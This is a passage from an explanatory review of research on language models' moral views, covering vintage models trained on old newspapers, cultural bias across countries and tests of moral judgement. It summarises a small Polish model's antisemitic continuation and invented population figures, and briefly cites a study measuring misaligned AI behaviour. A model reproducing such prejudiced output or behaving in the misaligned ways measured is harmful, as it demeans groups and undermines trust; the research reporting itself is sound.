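Kocur's Polish models are much smaller than talkie, with at most 349 million parameters. Periodical issues make up 94% of the scanned documents in their corpus, and four fifths of the text comes from Jagiellonian University's digital library.

When Kocur gave the two larger models the period phrase for "The Jewish question in Galicia", both continued it as a newspaper column. The middle-sized model described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for local office, a stock figure in hostile writing of the time. The largest imitated a population report and made up the numbers. It put the number of foreign Jews at 700,000 and, within three lines, the number in the whole province at 82,000.

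That prompt names the subject, so it shows only that the models can produce such writing. Kocur also collected 2,577 continuations of neutral openings taken from documents that mention no group. Screening flagged 320 of them, about 12%, for naming a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. This suggests that about one in a hundred continuations of neutral openings is prejudiced, but three cases are too few to give a reliable rate. Automated judging did not give a reliable rate either. When five modern language models applied the same written definition of prejudice to a similar set, the highest rate was 6.3 times the lowest.

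The difference between the two kinds of prompt fits how pretraining works. To predict old newspapers well, a model has to produce antisemitic columns where an editor of the time would have printed them, and other material, such as birth notices, elsewhere. A model can therefore produce little antisemitic text on neutral prompts and still have learned the prejudice thoroughly.

### Novels by decade

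In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) gathered 593 bestselling novels published from 1950 to 2019. They took three modern, already trained models and gave separate copies of each further training on the novels of each decade. Each copy then completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", 50 times per sentence, and GPT-4 sorted the completions by the kind of person they described. The table gives some of the results for Meta's Llama 3.

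| Decade of the novels | Chief executive is a woman | Person defacing a monument is linked to Islam | Mathematician is Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8% | 22% | 28% |
| 1960s | 4% | 34% | 26% |
| 1970s | 8% | 18% | 28% |
| 1980s | 4% | 36% | 22% |
| 1990s | 12% | 26% | 28% |
| 2000s | 12% | 38% | 14% |
| 2010s | 22% | 48% | 6% |

Madhusudan and colleagues connect the rise in female chief executives with feminism in the 1990s, and the rise in hostile associations with Islam after 2000 with the attacks of September 11, 2001. The numbers are too rough to support such precise explanations. With 50 completions per sentence, the rise in female chief executives from 8% to 22% means eleven women instead of four. The link between Islam and vandalism was already 36% for the 1980s.

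The column on mathematicians is harder to explain. The copy trained on 1950s bestsellers described Black mathematicians more often than white ones, 28% against 20%. It is very unlikely to have learned this from those novels, whose authors were predominantly white. The result probably comes from the modern model's original training. Madhusudan and colleagues argue that the books were the main influence, because three different models ended up with similar stereotypes, such as describing nurses as women about 70% of the time. But all three had also learned from modern text, which contains the same stereotype.

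The study also measured who appears in which role. A novelist can write about a male chief executive without thinking that women should not run companies, so the study gives some evidence that new text shifts a model's associations but less evidence that it shifts the model's moral views.

### Adding moral text, and losing it again

Other researchers have tried to give models a moral concern that gets little attention in ordinary text. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained on 3,000 artificial documents containing compassionate reasoning about animals. This training took place between pretraining and post-training, a stage called mid-training. The team then trained one copy of the model on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as answering questions and summarising, and another on 5,000 programming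 examples. A separate model scored both copies' answers to questions involving animals and to broader moral questions.

| Training after the animal documents | Animal questions, English | Animal questions, other languages | Other moral questions, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% | 58.0% |
| Helpfulness examples | 35.7% | 22.9% | 46.4% |
| Programming examples | 65.2% | 48.6% | 71.9% |

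One question came from an Australian farmer who was thinking of culling several hundred wild horses. The copy trained on helpfulness recommended culling and fencing, and discussed permits and the cost of shooting from the air. The copy trained on programming also put culling first, but mentioned that it is hard to do humanely and went on to discuss fertility control and rehoming.

Seawell and colleagues suggest that training on helpfulness examples interferes with what the model had learned because those examples closely resemble moral conversation, while training on programming does not interfere. They also point to the pressure to please users, who seldom ask about animals and may not welcome the subject. The model's concern for animals dropped in other languages after training only in English, which suggests that more than its English phrasing had changed. That concern may still exist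 in some form, since other research they cite suggests that this kind of training tends to suppress what a model has learned without erasing it.

Some of the fall was probably unrelated to compassion. The helpfulness copy scored only 22% on the test's control questions, against 56% for the starting model, and the helpfulness examples are known to contain errors. The study compared only two kinds of later training, so it cannot show whether programming is unusually harmless or helpfulness unusually damaging. When the team used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them, both copies' scores fell, to 30.3% after programming and 15.4% after helpfulness. The comparison also left out an ordinary Llama that had never been trained on the animal documents, so it does not show how much compassion those documents had added.

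The result on broader moral questions is less certain, because the gap between the two copies was 25.5 points on 67 English questions but only 2.8 points on the English part of a second run that also included Malay and Hindi.

The effect of text added earlier seems to fade too. Seawell and colleagues summarise a 2026 study in which Tice and colleagues included writing about well-behaved AI in pretraining. This cut a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, but post-training then weakened the effect.

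These results seem to conflict with the finding of Christian and colleagues that reward models keep leanings from pretraining. The amount of text may explain the difference. A preference for love or freedom could draw on an enormous number of sentences throughout a corpus, whereas the compassion for animals came from 3,000 documents used near the end of training. If so, developers can add a neglected value with relatively little text, but they would have to keep reinforcing it.

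### Could a vintage model criticise its own period?

Talkie's verdicts don't show that a model can only repeat the morality of its corpus, because the experiment was not designed to find dissent. Yakura and colleagues favoured the verdict that came up most often. If talkie had approved of interracial marriage in eight of its 25 answers, players of the guessing game would not have known. Its answers on euthanasia and spanking did fall on both sides.

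Dissent appeared in print before 1931. John Stuart Mill published *The Subjection of Women* in 1869, and the journalist Ida B. Wells wrote against lynching in the 1890s. A model that predicts the period's writing well must be able to predict theirs too.

The participants also often pointed out that talkie endorsed equality in general but contradicted this when it came to particular groups. Its training text had evidently given it a principle that could be used to criticize some of its verdicts, although the participants made the criticism, not talkie. A more capable model might do so unprompted, depending on how well models can reason past the defects of their moral data.

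Talkie is a poor test of whether a model can go beyond its training text. Yakura and colleagues kept the main task short partly because talkie has trouble staying coherent in long conversations. The best evidence that vintage models can go beyond their text comes from programming. Levine and colleagues showed theirs a few examples in Python, a programming language created decades after 1930, and asked for new programs. The models managed only very simple ones. For instance, given a program that shifted each letter of a message five places forward, talkie wrote the one that shifted them back. Performance improved slowly but steadily with model size. However, moral arguments can't be checked as simply as programs, which anyone can run to see whether they work.

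Published results don't show whether any vintage model has reached a moral view ahead of its period. Talkie departed from the oldest polls on three of eight subjects. One was abortion, where the poll asked about a specific case. Yakura and colleagues do not name the other two, so talkie may have been ahead of public opinion or behind it on those. An answer ahead of its period could come from a postwar book that leaked into the training text or from Claude's part in the chat training. It could also match Mill's view, in which case the model would be no further ahead than an author in its training text.

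A convincing case of a model going beyond the moral views in its training text would need a base model with no modern help, a carefully checked corpus, and a conclusion that is hard to find in that corpus but follows from things its authors accepted. The model would also have to reach the same conclusion when the question was reworded, because almost any opinion will turn up in enough random samples. Training models of several sizes on the same old text would help too. If larger models more often objected to a common verdict and gave good reasons, that would be evidence that greater ability can make up for some of the record's flaws. If they only became better at imitating both the majority and its critics, greater ability alone would look much less promising.

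## Whose moral views do models represent badly?

Researchers can't ask the people of 1930 whether talkie has their views right, but they can ask people in Nigeria, Japan or Peru about a modern model. Some of these societies appear far more often than others in the text that models learn from, so comparing countries can test whether models know less about the moral views of societies that appear less often.

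Psychologists call the best-documented societies WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. People from these societies have long made up most participants in psychology experiments, and they produce much of the text that models train on. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an audit of more than 1,800 training datasets by the Data Provenance Initiative. The vast majority came from Europe and North America, followed by East Asia, while creators in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2%.

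Psychology's skew matters here because the tests come from psychology. According to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, the original study of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire relied on large Western samples, mainly from the United States, and the questionnaire's five categories did not hold up in a later study of 27 countries. The 2023 revision did better in 19 countries. When a model and a country's people answer such a test differently, the test may be partly at fault.

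### Nineteen countries and six open models

In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave the revised questionnaire to small and large versions of three openly available models: Llama from the United States, Mistral from France and Qwen from China. Each prompt assigned the model a country. The model then rated 36 statements, such as "I believe chastity is an important virtue," from 1 to 5 for how well they described it. Münker repeated this 50 times for each model and country, then compared the answers with those of people from the same 19 countries.

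| Model | Billions of parameters | Average gap from human answers | Questions, out of 36, where the named country detectably changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 1.64 | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 2.01 | 21 (another 13 untestable) |
| Mistral | 7 | 3.49 | 2 |
| Mistral | 123 | 1.04 | 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.82 | 34 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 | 1.14 | 33 |

Two answers on this scale can differ by at most 4 points, but the small Mistral's average gap for Egypt is 4.79. The gaps therefore cannot be plain differences in points and are useful only for ranking.

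Larger models did not reliably come closer to the human answers. The large Mistral came much closer than the small one, but the small Llama and Qwen both came closer than their larger versions.

Münker concludes that the models blur the differences between cultures. That is clearly true of the small Mistral, which showed so few detectable differences that chance could explain them, since chance alone would produce about two in 36 questions. The small Llama also hardly varied its answers on loyalty and authority, where people in different countries disagree most. But three of the six models gave different answers for different countries on at least 32 questions. Those answers may still have been wrong, because the test detects only whether answers differ.

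Münker's country figures do not support his further conclusion that the models represent Western views better. The average gap across all six models was smaller for the five African countries (1.42) than for the five European ones (1.57). South Africa had the smallest gap of any country and Japan by far the largest.

### The study behind the 2026 headlines

In 2026, news reports that AI misjudges the morals of people outside the West described *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari. It used the same revised questionnaire with a larger human sample, 90,802 people in 48 countries, and adjusted their answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. The team asked several versions of OpenAI's GPT, up to GPT-4o, to estimate how the average person in each country would answer, rather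 than to play a role, and also tested models from Meta and Google, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*.

To measure the error for a country, the team treated its six scores, one for each moral foundation, as a point in space and calculated how far away the model's estimate was:

distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₆ − h₆)²]

Here m is the model's estimate for a foundation and h is the human score. If the model's estimates are half a point too low on all six foundations, the distance is about 1.22. The distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

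The models overestimated how strongly people in the United States, Canada and Australia hold moral concerns, and underestimated this for people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate concern for care and underestimate concern for purity. The team found a similar pattern with a different theory of morality, using data from 63 countries.

*EvalMORAAL* (2025) also found a regional gap when it compared 20 models with international surveys. The models' ratings correlated with public opinion at 0.82 on average in Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere.

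Part of the underestimate may come from how people fill in questionnaires. Agreeing with any of the 36 statements raises the score, and survey researchers have long known that people in some countries agree more readily than people in others, regardless of a statement's content. If Nigerians do this more than Canadians, some of their apparently stronger moral concern comes from how they answer. But this tendency would not easily explain why the models erred more on some foundations than on others. The human sample also came from the internet, so it probably over-represents educated and well-connected people, especially in poorer countries.

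### The same questions in other languages

A model might represent Moroccan morality more accurately when prompted in Arabic, because Moroccans wrote some of its Arabic training text. The *Proceedings* team tested this with 4,666 new participants in nine countries where English is not the main language, giving people and models the questions in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations.

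Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, took 13 questions from two large international surveys. The questions ask whether acts such as cheating on taxes, divorce or euthanasia can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They put these to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in the languages the surveys had used in each country, without naming the country. The model's answers changed with the language, but they matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The model's answers also differed less between Western and non-Western countries than the survey answers did.

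The gap between the model's answers and public opinion varied by subject. Its answers on bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging were almost equally strict in every language, and stricter than the views of most populations. On abortion, divorce, homosexuality and casual sex, its answers clustered around those of Western countries. Vicario and colleagues describe the model as stricter on these subjects than people outside the West, which seems to conflict with their finding that Western countries are more accepting. People nearly everywhere reject political violence, but the model's answers were more permissive than public opinion and varied more between countries.

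Some of the blurring comes from the method. The model gives essentially the same answers for Argentina and Chile because both use Spanish, however much their people differ.

Other 2026 studies suggest that a language is a poor guide to its speakers' morality. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared models' moral ratings across nine language communities. The ratings differed no more in stories where institutions matter than in control stories, though they should have if models had absorbed what people learn from living under particular institutions. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave 13 models moral dilemmas in English and Chinese and separately set the language of the models' explanations. The language of the explanation accounted for about twice as much of the variation in verdicts as the language of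 the dilemma. A Chinese question may therefore get a rather different verdict if the model reasons about it in English.

### Missing knowledge or a default voice

A model could misjudge Moroccans because it has learned little about them, or because it has learned about them but answers from another group's perspective unless told otherwise. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* notes that earlier research had not clearly separated misrepresentation from a lack of data. Filling gaps in what a model has learned takes more or better text, while a sentence in the prompt can change its default perspective.

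A model can know a local fact but not use it by default. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are. It answered orange, although most pumpkins in Japan are green. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. They also measured how adding a phrase such as "I live in Turkey" to questions changed the internal activity of a small Gemma model. Adding the average change to the model's activity on questions that named no country made local answers more common, so the model already held the information and the phrase had only brought it out. Their questions were about names, cities and cultural facts, so the result applies to morality only by analogy.

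Post-training may strengthen the default. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on questions whose answers depend on the country, without naming a country. Asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model gave the date of the American constitution. Across the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, although it would be correct for only 26%. Often the models gave the right local answer and added the American one. In every model family compared, the post-trained version had a stronger American bias than the version without post-training, apparently because post-trained models list more possible answers and tend to include the American one. This study also covered facts, not moral norms.

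The most direct test for values is to change only how the question refers to the country. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) did this in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, in seven languages and 13 countries. They measured the distance between a model's answer and the country's real answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much closer each kind of prompt brought the model to the country's answers than a prompt in English that named no country.

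| Model | Local language only | "I am from Egypt" | "Answer as if you are from Egypt" | "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language did almost nothing, or made the answers worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, and better than asking them to play a member of the culture. Münker's role-playing prompts may therefore have understated what his models had learned.

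The improvements are still small, with the best prompt reducing GPT-5.4's distance from 0.343 to 0.270. Some distance is unavoidable, because the model gave one answer where a population is divided. The improvements were also concentrated in subjects that outsiders often write about, above all religion, and were much smaller on questions about democracy and trust in institutions. Jais, an Arabic-focused model, did worse at predicting answers from Arab countries than all four general models, although it was also small.

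The strongest evidence that current models know much about different populations' values comes from Daryani, Bogen and Daepp's *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026). They used ten indicators from the World Values Survey to place 40 countries on two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular ones, and the other from a concern with physical and economic security to a concern with self-expression and tolerance. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate how a population's answers would be distributed.

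When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position. An answer at the centre of the map would have been only 0.40 away, so the models' default was not a neutral average of the world. Naming the country cut the error by about two thirds, to between 0.15 and 0.24. The models also mostly kept countries as far apart as they really are, although Claude compressed the traditional–secular axis to 65% of its true width.

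The models may have seen published results of this famous survey, which would make the task easier than predicting unrecorded opinion. But they do not seem to be simply reproducing memorized tables, because they did badly on earlier years. For the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced only 45% to 68% of the change.

The models' errors also do not depend in any simple way on how much text is available. They placed Iran most accurately, and their five worst placements included Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Daryani and colleagues point out that most of these have languages with plenty of text on the web.

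On balance, the evidence suggests that current models sound Western when nobody names a country mainly because they have a default voice. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the *Proceedings* study did name the country and still found large errors. Its models were older than those of Daryani and colleagues, and its questions were more narrowly moral, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains. A third possibility is that models have plenty of information, but of the wrong kind. Much of the English text about Morocco comes from people who are not Moroccan, and a model trained on it would learn what outsiders think Moroccans believe. That would fit the stereotyped errors and the better results on conspicuous subjects like religion, as well as another finding by Veselovsky and colleagues, that naming a country made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped.

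### What a national average leaves out

Even a perfect match on these questionnaires would show little. If a country's average answer to the chastity statement is 3, everyone may hold the view moderately, or half the people may hold it strongly and the other half not at all, a difference a visitor would soon notice.

A single score can also combine attitudes that people hold separately. Someone may obey their mother but distrust the government, for example. The revised questionnaire counts obedience to parents and approval of a strong leader towards the same authority score, but Li and colleagues found evidence for splitting authority into a family part and an institutional part.

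The surveys also record what people tell an interviewer or type into a form. Someone who says that bribery is never justified may still pay a bribe to get a child into hospital, and neighbours may think no worse of them. A model could predict the survey answer perfectly without having learned this, or what size of gift would cause offence. A questionnaire cannot show whether a model has learned such things, because it does not cover them.

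## How well do current models judge moral cases?

A questionnaire shows how strongly someone agrees with a general statement, such as that chastity is an important virtue. But most everyday moral judgement concerns particular cases, where the person judging has to work out which facts matter. Researchers have tested language models on such cases for several years, and the results depend heavily on the test setup.

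### From BERT to Delphi

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, showed that a model can pick up common moral norms without being deliberately taught them. They studied BERT, an early Google model trained mainly on English books and Wikipedia. They gave it questions such as "Should I lie?" and found the direction in its internal activity along which the questions varied most. An action's position along this direction correlated at 0.79 with the yes-or-no answers of 234 people recruited online. "Killing time" was far from "killing people", but eating meat was level with stealing, and helping old people was only just above neutral. The correlation weakened or disappeared when the team used randomly chosen verbs to find the direction.

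A model's predictions can correlate highly with people's moral ratings and still contain large errors, because correlation measures only whether the two rise and fall together. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model predicted how people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the average ratings of 940 people but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better.

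Some developers have trained models specifically to give moral verdicts. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early system, MedEthEx, which learned from the verdicts of one medical ethicist and could not learn from two who disagreed. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, learned from the crowd judgements in the Commonsense Norm Bank. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) reports that social media users began posting Delphi's flawed verdicts almost immediately, and that the developers issued updates to stop it from giving racist and sexist ones.

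*A Word on Machine Ethics* also criticised the method, arguing that averaging people's judgements favours the majority view, right or wrong. When Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi standard questionnaires, it ranked care and fairness highest, as they had expected based on what they knew about the crowdworkers. It accepted every statement that all people's well-being counts equally, and none that allowed harming someone for a greater good. These results are hard to interpret because in early trials Delphi agreed with every statement in one questionnaire, and the team had to write mildly opposed versions to find any differences.

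### Advice that people prefer

Later chatbots give reasons along with their verdicts, and people often like the reasons. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who had written them. They rated GPT-4's higher than those written by university undergraduates, which was not a demanding comparison.

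*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral problems in "The Ethicist", a column in The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but there was no significant difference on nuance. In a companion study, people also rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary participants.

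Scientific American quotes the team's conclusion that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". But the study measured what readers thought of the advice, and readers can prefer advice for reasons that have little to do with its moral quality. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the high ratings in their study to GPT-4's style.

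If someone writes to a columnist about a brother who is cheating an elderly aunt, one reply might warmly consider the brother's difficulties and suggest a frank talk with him. A blunter reply might point out that the letter never mentions what the aunt wants. Many readers might prefer the first, and their ratings would not show that only the second had noticed the omission of the aunt's wishes. People who write to advice columns have also already decided what their problem is, so GPT-4o did not have to recognize that there was one.

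### Finding what matters in a case

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues tested whether models can pick out the morally relevant facts in a case. Most published test cases already do this for the model, which Kilov and colleagues call pre-highlighting. The cases leave out irrelevant facts, use loaded words such as "steal", and end with a question that announces a dilemma. One begins with a policeman named Thanh who "faces a moral dilemma". It contains almost nothing except a graffiti-removal project that would cover up some artistic murals, so the murals must be what matters.

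Their first experiment used twelve published cases and six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model had to pick out the morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each mattered, reach a judgement, and say what further information would help. Twenty-two members of the public did the same, and the researchers chose the best human answer to each case. Then 590 raters compared answers in pairs, without being told which came from a model.

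The researchers turned these comparisons into a score for each model, β, with the public's answers fixed at zero:

P(rater prefers the model's answer to the human one) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

A score of 0 means that raters chose the model half the time. A score of 0.33 means about 58% of the time.

The second experiment started from 351 unpublished stories about everyday life. GPT-4o rewrote 30 of them to remove morally loaded language and add irrelevant details, and an expert in moral philosophy chose twelve. A new group of 586 raters compared the answers, which now included some by professional philosophers. The table shows the results for picking out the relevant features, including the share of comparisons each model would win against the public.

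| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | no clear difference |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | −0.21 (45%) |

No model did worse than the public on the published cases in any of the five tasks. On the new cases, three models did worse than the public at finding the relevant features, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse at weighing them. All six were about level with the public at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion. The models were therefore weak at noticing what mattered, which is the part of moral skill that writers are least likely to record.

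The differences are modest, however. The new cases, unlike the old ones, contained irrelevant details and could not have been in any model's training text, and either change might explain the fall. GPT-4o had also rewritten the new cases, which may have helped keep its score steady.

The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five tasks. Training in philosophy may not help with everyday cases, or the raters may not have recognised better answers. On average, about 73% of raters agreed on the winner of a comparison, but with eight or nine raters, about 64% would agree if they chose at random. If the raters missed real differences between philosophers and other people, they may also have missed some between models and people.

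### Smells, picnics and moral verdicts

Good moral judgment includes ignoring details that don't matter. Psychologists have reported that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, although critics dispute some of these experiments. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness in models. They collected 60 "moral distractors", half short texts and half images. The texts described things such as a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell, and the team removed any serious enough to excuse someone from a duty, such as a death in the family.

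The researchers placed each text before a moral case and joined the two with the word "Later". Some cases were clear, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, and in others both options broke a moral rule. For cases where one action followed a rule and the other broke it, they measured:

moral action probability = p(follows the rule) / (p(follows the rule) + p(breaks the rule))

Unpleasant texts lowered this probability in every model. The largest drop, more than 30 percentage points on clear cases, was in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. But pleasant and neutral texts also lowered that model's score. Across the models, unpleasant texts lowered scores by at most a little over 10 points more than neutral texts did. Much of the 30-point drop therefore came from putting any unrelated text before the question, whatever its tone.

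The effect of mood was clearer when models judged other people. On 500 everyday situations from the Norm Bank, unpleasant texts made a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters more likely to answer "It's wrong", by more than 20 points compared with no text and more than 15 compared with a neutral text. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, was much steadier. Its judgements did not change significantly on the Norm Bank or on 250 longer posts from a Reddit forum, though unpleasant texts did lower its moral action probability on the clear cases. Images had weaker effects than texts, and the largest average drop was about one point.

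Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce its effect, and in two models it increased the effect. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect on clear cases but did not remove it. In one case, the Qwen model was asked to choose an action, but part of its written reasoning was about what the user was likely to do. It suggested that an earlier experience with an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood.

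Shaw and colleagues suggest that the training corpus may be partly responsible. Stories in which people behave well under bad conditions may be rare, while writers often use a bad experience to excuse bad behaviour. If so, the models have learned a pattern in what people write and misapplied it. The team did not examine training text to test this. They also compared their results with earlier psychology experiments instead of giving people the same distractors, so it is unclear whether the models are more easily swayed than people.

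Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld because they had not allowed for such effects.

### Three problems for any test

These results help explain why Haas, Bridgers, May and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nature* that current tests cannot establish moral competence. Their paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, sets out three problems that a convincing test would have to deal with.

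The first problem, called the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning it has read without working through the case. Since models have probably read the well-known dilemmas and the commentary on them, May told UAB that researchers need cases the models have never seen, designed so that a model cannot guess the answer people expect. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Researchers should also repeat each case in different forms, because some models have given opposite answers to the same question when its format changed from multiple choice to a short open reply.

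The second problem is that many considerations interact. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but most people accept it when the lie protects a surprise party. It makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. A good test would therefore vary both details that should change the verdict and details that should not. Shaw and colleagues varied only the second kind, so a model that gave the same answer to every question would get a perfect score.

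The third is moral pluralism. Moral standards differ between societies and areas of life, so no single answer key will work for a model used worldwide. Haas and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to develop separate tests for different cultures.

Few existing tests come close to meeting these demands. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that evaluated models' moral abilities. Of these, 52 compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer, such as a crowd's or an expert's, and only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference. Three tested whether a model recognised that it needed more information. Only one required models to pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of events.

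### Do larger models judge more as people do?

Studies disagree on whether larger models judge moral cases more like people do, partly because they measure agreement with people on very different questions. In the Moral Machine experiment, people chose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), bin Ahmad and Takemoto gave thousands of these cases to 52 models. They calculated how much each of nine features, such as the number or age of the people, influenced a model's choices, and how far the results were from human preferences. Among openly available models, larger ones were closer to human preferences, and those with more than 10 billion parameters were relatively close.

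However, newer versions were not consistently closer to human preferences, and some strong models exaggerated them. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, group size had an influence of about 0.6 on people's choices and over 0.9 on GPT-4's. The cases also used the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2", which Oh and Demberg found can affect the answers.

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong 116 short scenes were, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), and compared the ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. In one scene a teenager laughs at an amputee on the subway, and in another an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. The models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity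 as less serious, with the widest gap on loyalty.

For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average. Kirgis based this on a chart that reduces the ratings to two dimensions, and calls the results preliminary. The companies' newest models also tend to be their most capable, so the effects of size, ability and changes in post-training are hard to separate. Models from the same company gave similar ratings, which suggests post-training plays a part. Kirgis speculates that the gap on loyalty arises because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly.

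Both findings can be true. A very small model may misread a crash scenario or answer almost at random, while a larger one that understands it will agree with nearly everyone that saving five lives is better than saving one. Understanding the question therefore brings a model closer to the average human answer. People disagree much more about whether a joke at a company's expense is disloyal. Once a model is large enough to understand that scene, its rating may depend more on the outlook it acquired in training than on further gains in ability.

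### When disagreement is a mistake

A model's distance from the average human rating does not show which of them is wrong. Suppose Americans rate the employee's joke at 2 on average and a model rates it at 1. That distance of 1 could arise in three ways. The model may have failed to account for the risk that the joke would lose his colleagues a contract. It may have accounted for that risk but rated the joke harmless because the bad year was public knowledge. Or post-training may have taught it to give loyalty less weight in general, regardless of the details of this case.

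The average may also be wrong. If the joke really deserves a 1, models that rate it 1 and 3 are equally far from the average, although the first is correct and the second is less accurate than the average.

Changing the scene can help distinguish these possibilities. A model with a considered view should rate the joke as worse if it reveals confidential figures, but should keep the same rating if only the employee's name changes. Kirgis examined the models' explanations and found that their moral vocabulary roughly matched their ratings. But the models were instructed to give the rating first and an optional explanation afterwards, so they may have composed the explanation to fit the rating.

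### Scoring the reasons instead of the verdict

Another approach is to check whether an answer includes the right considerations. The benchmark *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) contains 1,000 dilemmas, each with a rubric in which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should make. A separate model checks each answer against these points. Strong models have generally met between 60% and 75% of the weighted criteria, which seemed to show that they reason rather poorly about morality.

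Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think this conclusion is too pessimistic. The philosophers had to list every relevant point, while the models had to write an ordinary answer, which rarely mentions everything. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the philosophers' rubrics the models' rubrics covered.

| Model | Covered in the model's own rubric | Covered in its ordinary answer |
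|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 81.2% | 54.4% |

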